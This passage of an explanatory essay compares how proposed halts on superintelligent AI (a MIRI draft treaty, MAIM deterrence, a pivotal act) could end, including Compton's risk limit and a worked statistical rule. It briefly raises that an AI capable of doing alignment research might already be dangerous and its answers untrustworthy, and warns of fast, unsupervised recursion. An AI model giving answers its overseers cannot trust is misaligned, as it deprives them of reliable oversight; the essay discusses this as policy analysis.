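| What should happen first? | Reliable alignment methods and controls on misuse | Economic growth, better relations and joint supervision | Nobody has agreed |
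| Who could end it? | The Executive Council, by consensus | All the states able to sabotage a project, by choosing not to | Whoever controls the AI |

The MIRI draft would last indefinitely and sets no conditions for lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest some possible ones. Alignment researchers would need years of success in solving problems, and experts would have to agree that their methods would work on ASI. World leaders might also want plans for unemployment and for preventing a few people from gaining too much power. The world would begin to build ASI only after this work, and under continued supervision.

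The halt could end gradually. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could permit more kinds of AI as researchers came to understand them better, and that an international scientific project could develop advanced AI slowly. But they say that researchers lack even a theoretical plan for becoming confident that ASI is safe, and that the halt should last as long as necessary, even for centuries. They mention improving human intelligence and copying human brains into computers as other ways to make progress.

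Scher and colleagues would not rely on AI to shorten the wait by doing the alignment research, though they accept that this might work if companies were far more careful than they are now. An AI capable enough to solve the problem might already be dangerous, and people would not necessarily know whether to trust its answer. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, though it might still be too short.

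The draft provides for a review conference every three years, but amendments need the consent of both superpowers, so either could keep the ban in place after the other had decided that ASI was safe. A country that expected to lose a new race might do this even if it privately agreed. A joint project would reduce this problem by letting both countries share the results.

Political change could also end the halt before anyone had met the conditions. Barnett and Scher want it to be more durable than the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left three years later under a new president. If alignment took decades, the treaty would have to survive many changes of leadership.

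Hendrycks and colleagues have a shorter standoff in mind, one "not meant to persist for decades". They hope that AI will make countries richer and that relations between rivals will improve before states begin their slow, jointly supervised recursion.

They don't set a date or a technical test, but they do want the accepted risk to stay near Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb. It would be impossible to demonstrate this by experience alone. Statisticians have a simple rule for a series of independent trials without a failure: to be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below *p*, one needs about 3 ÷ *p* trials. For Compton's limit, that means:

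3 ÷ 0.000003 = 1,000,000

The world would need a million successful recursions to be this confident about the next one from experience alone. Compton's colleagues could use physics to calculate whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe much AI research as tinkering without a theory. Unless that changes, states will have to accept a lower standard or never start the recursion.

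MAIM could also be hard to end because any state able to sabotage the joint project could prolong the standoff. Russia, for example, might demand a larger share of the benefits before it agreed to leave the project alone. Or the standoff could end without an agreement if one country became secure enough to ignore its rivals' threats. That would probably lead to the fast, unsupervised recursion that MAIM was supposed to prevent.

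After a pivotal act, there would be no agreement to amend, and the actor would not need any rival's consent. Supporters of a pivotal act want to give researchers more time to solve alignment, but they have not agreed on who would check the solution or when others could build AI again. The actor could promise to hand these decisions to an international body, but nobody could make it keep the promise. The actor would also have the only powerful AI, so it would have the most to lose by letting others catch up.
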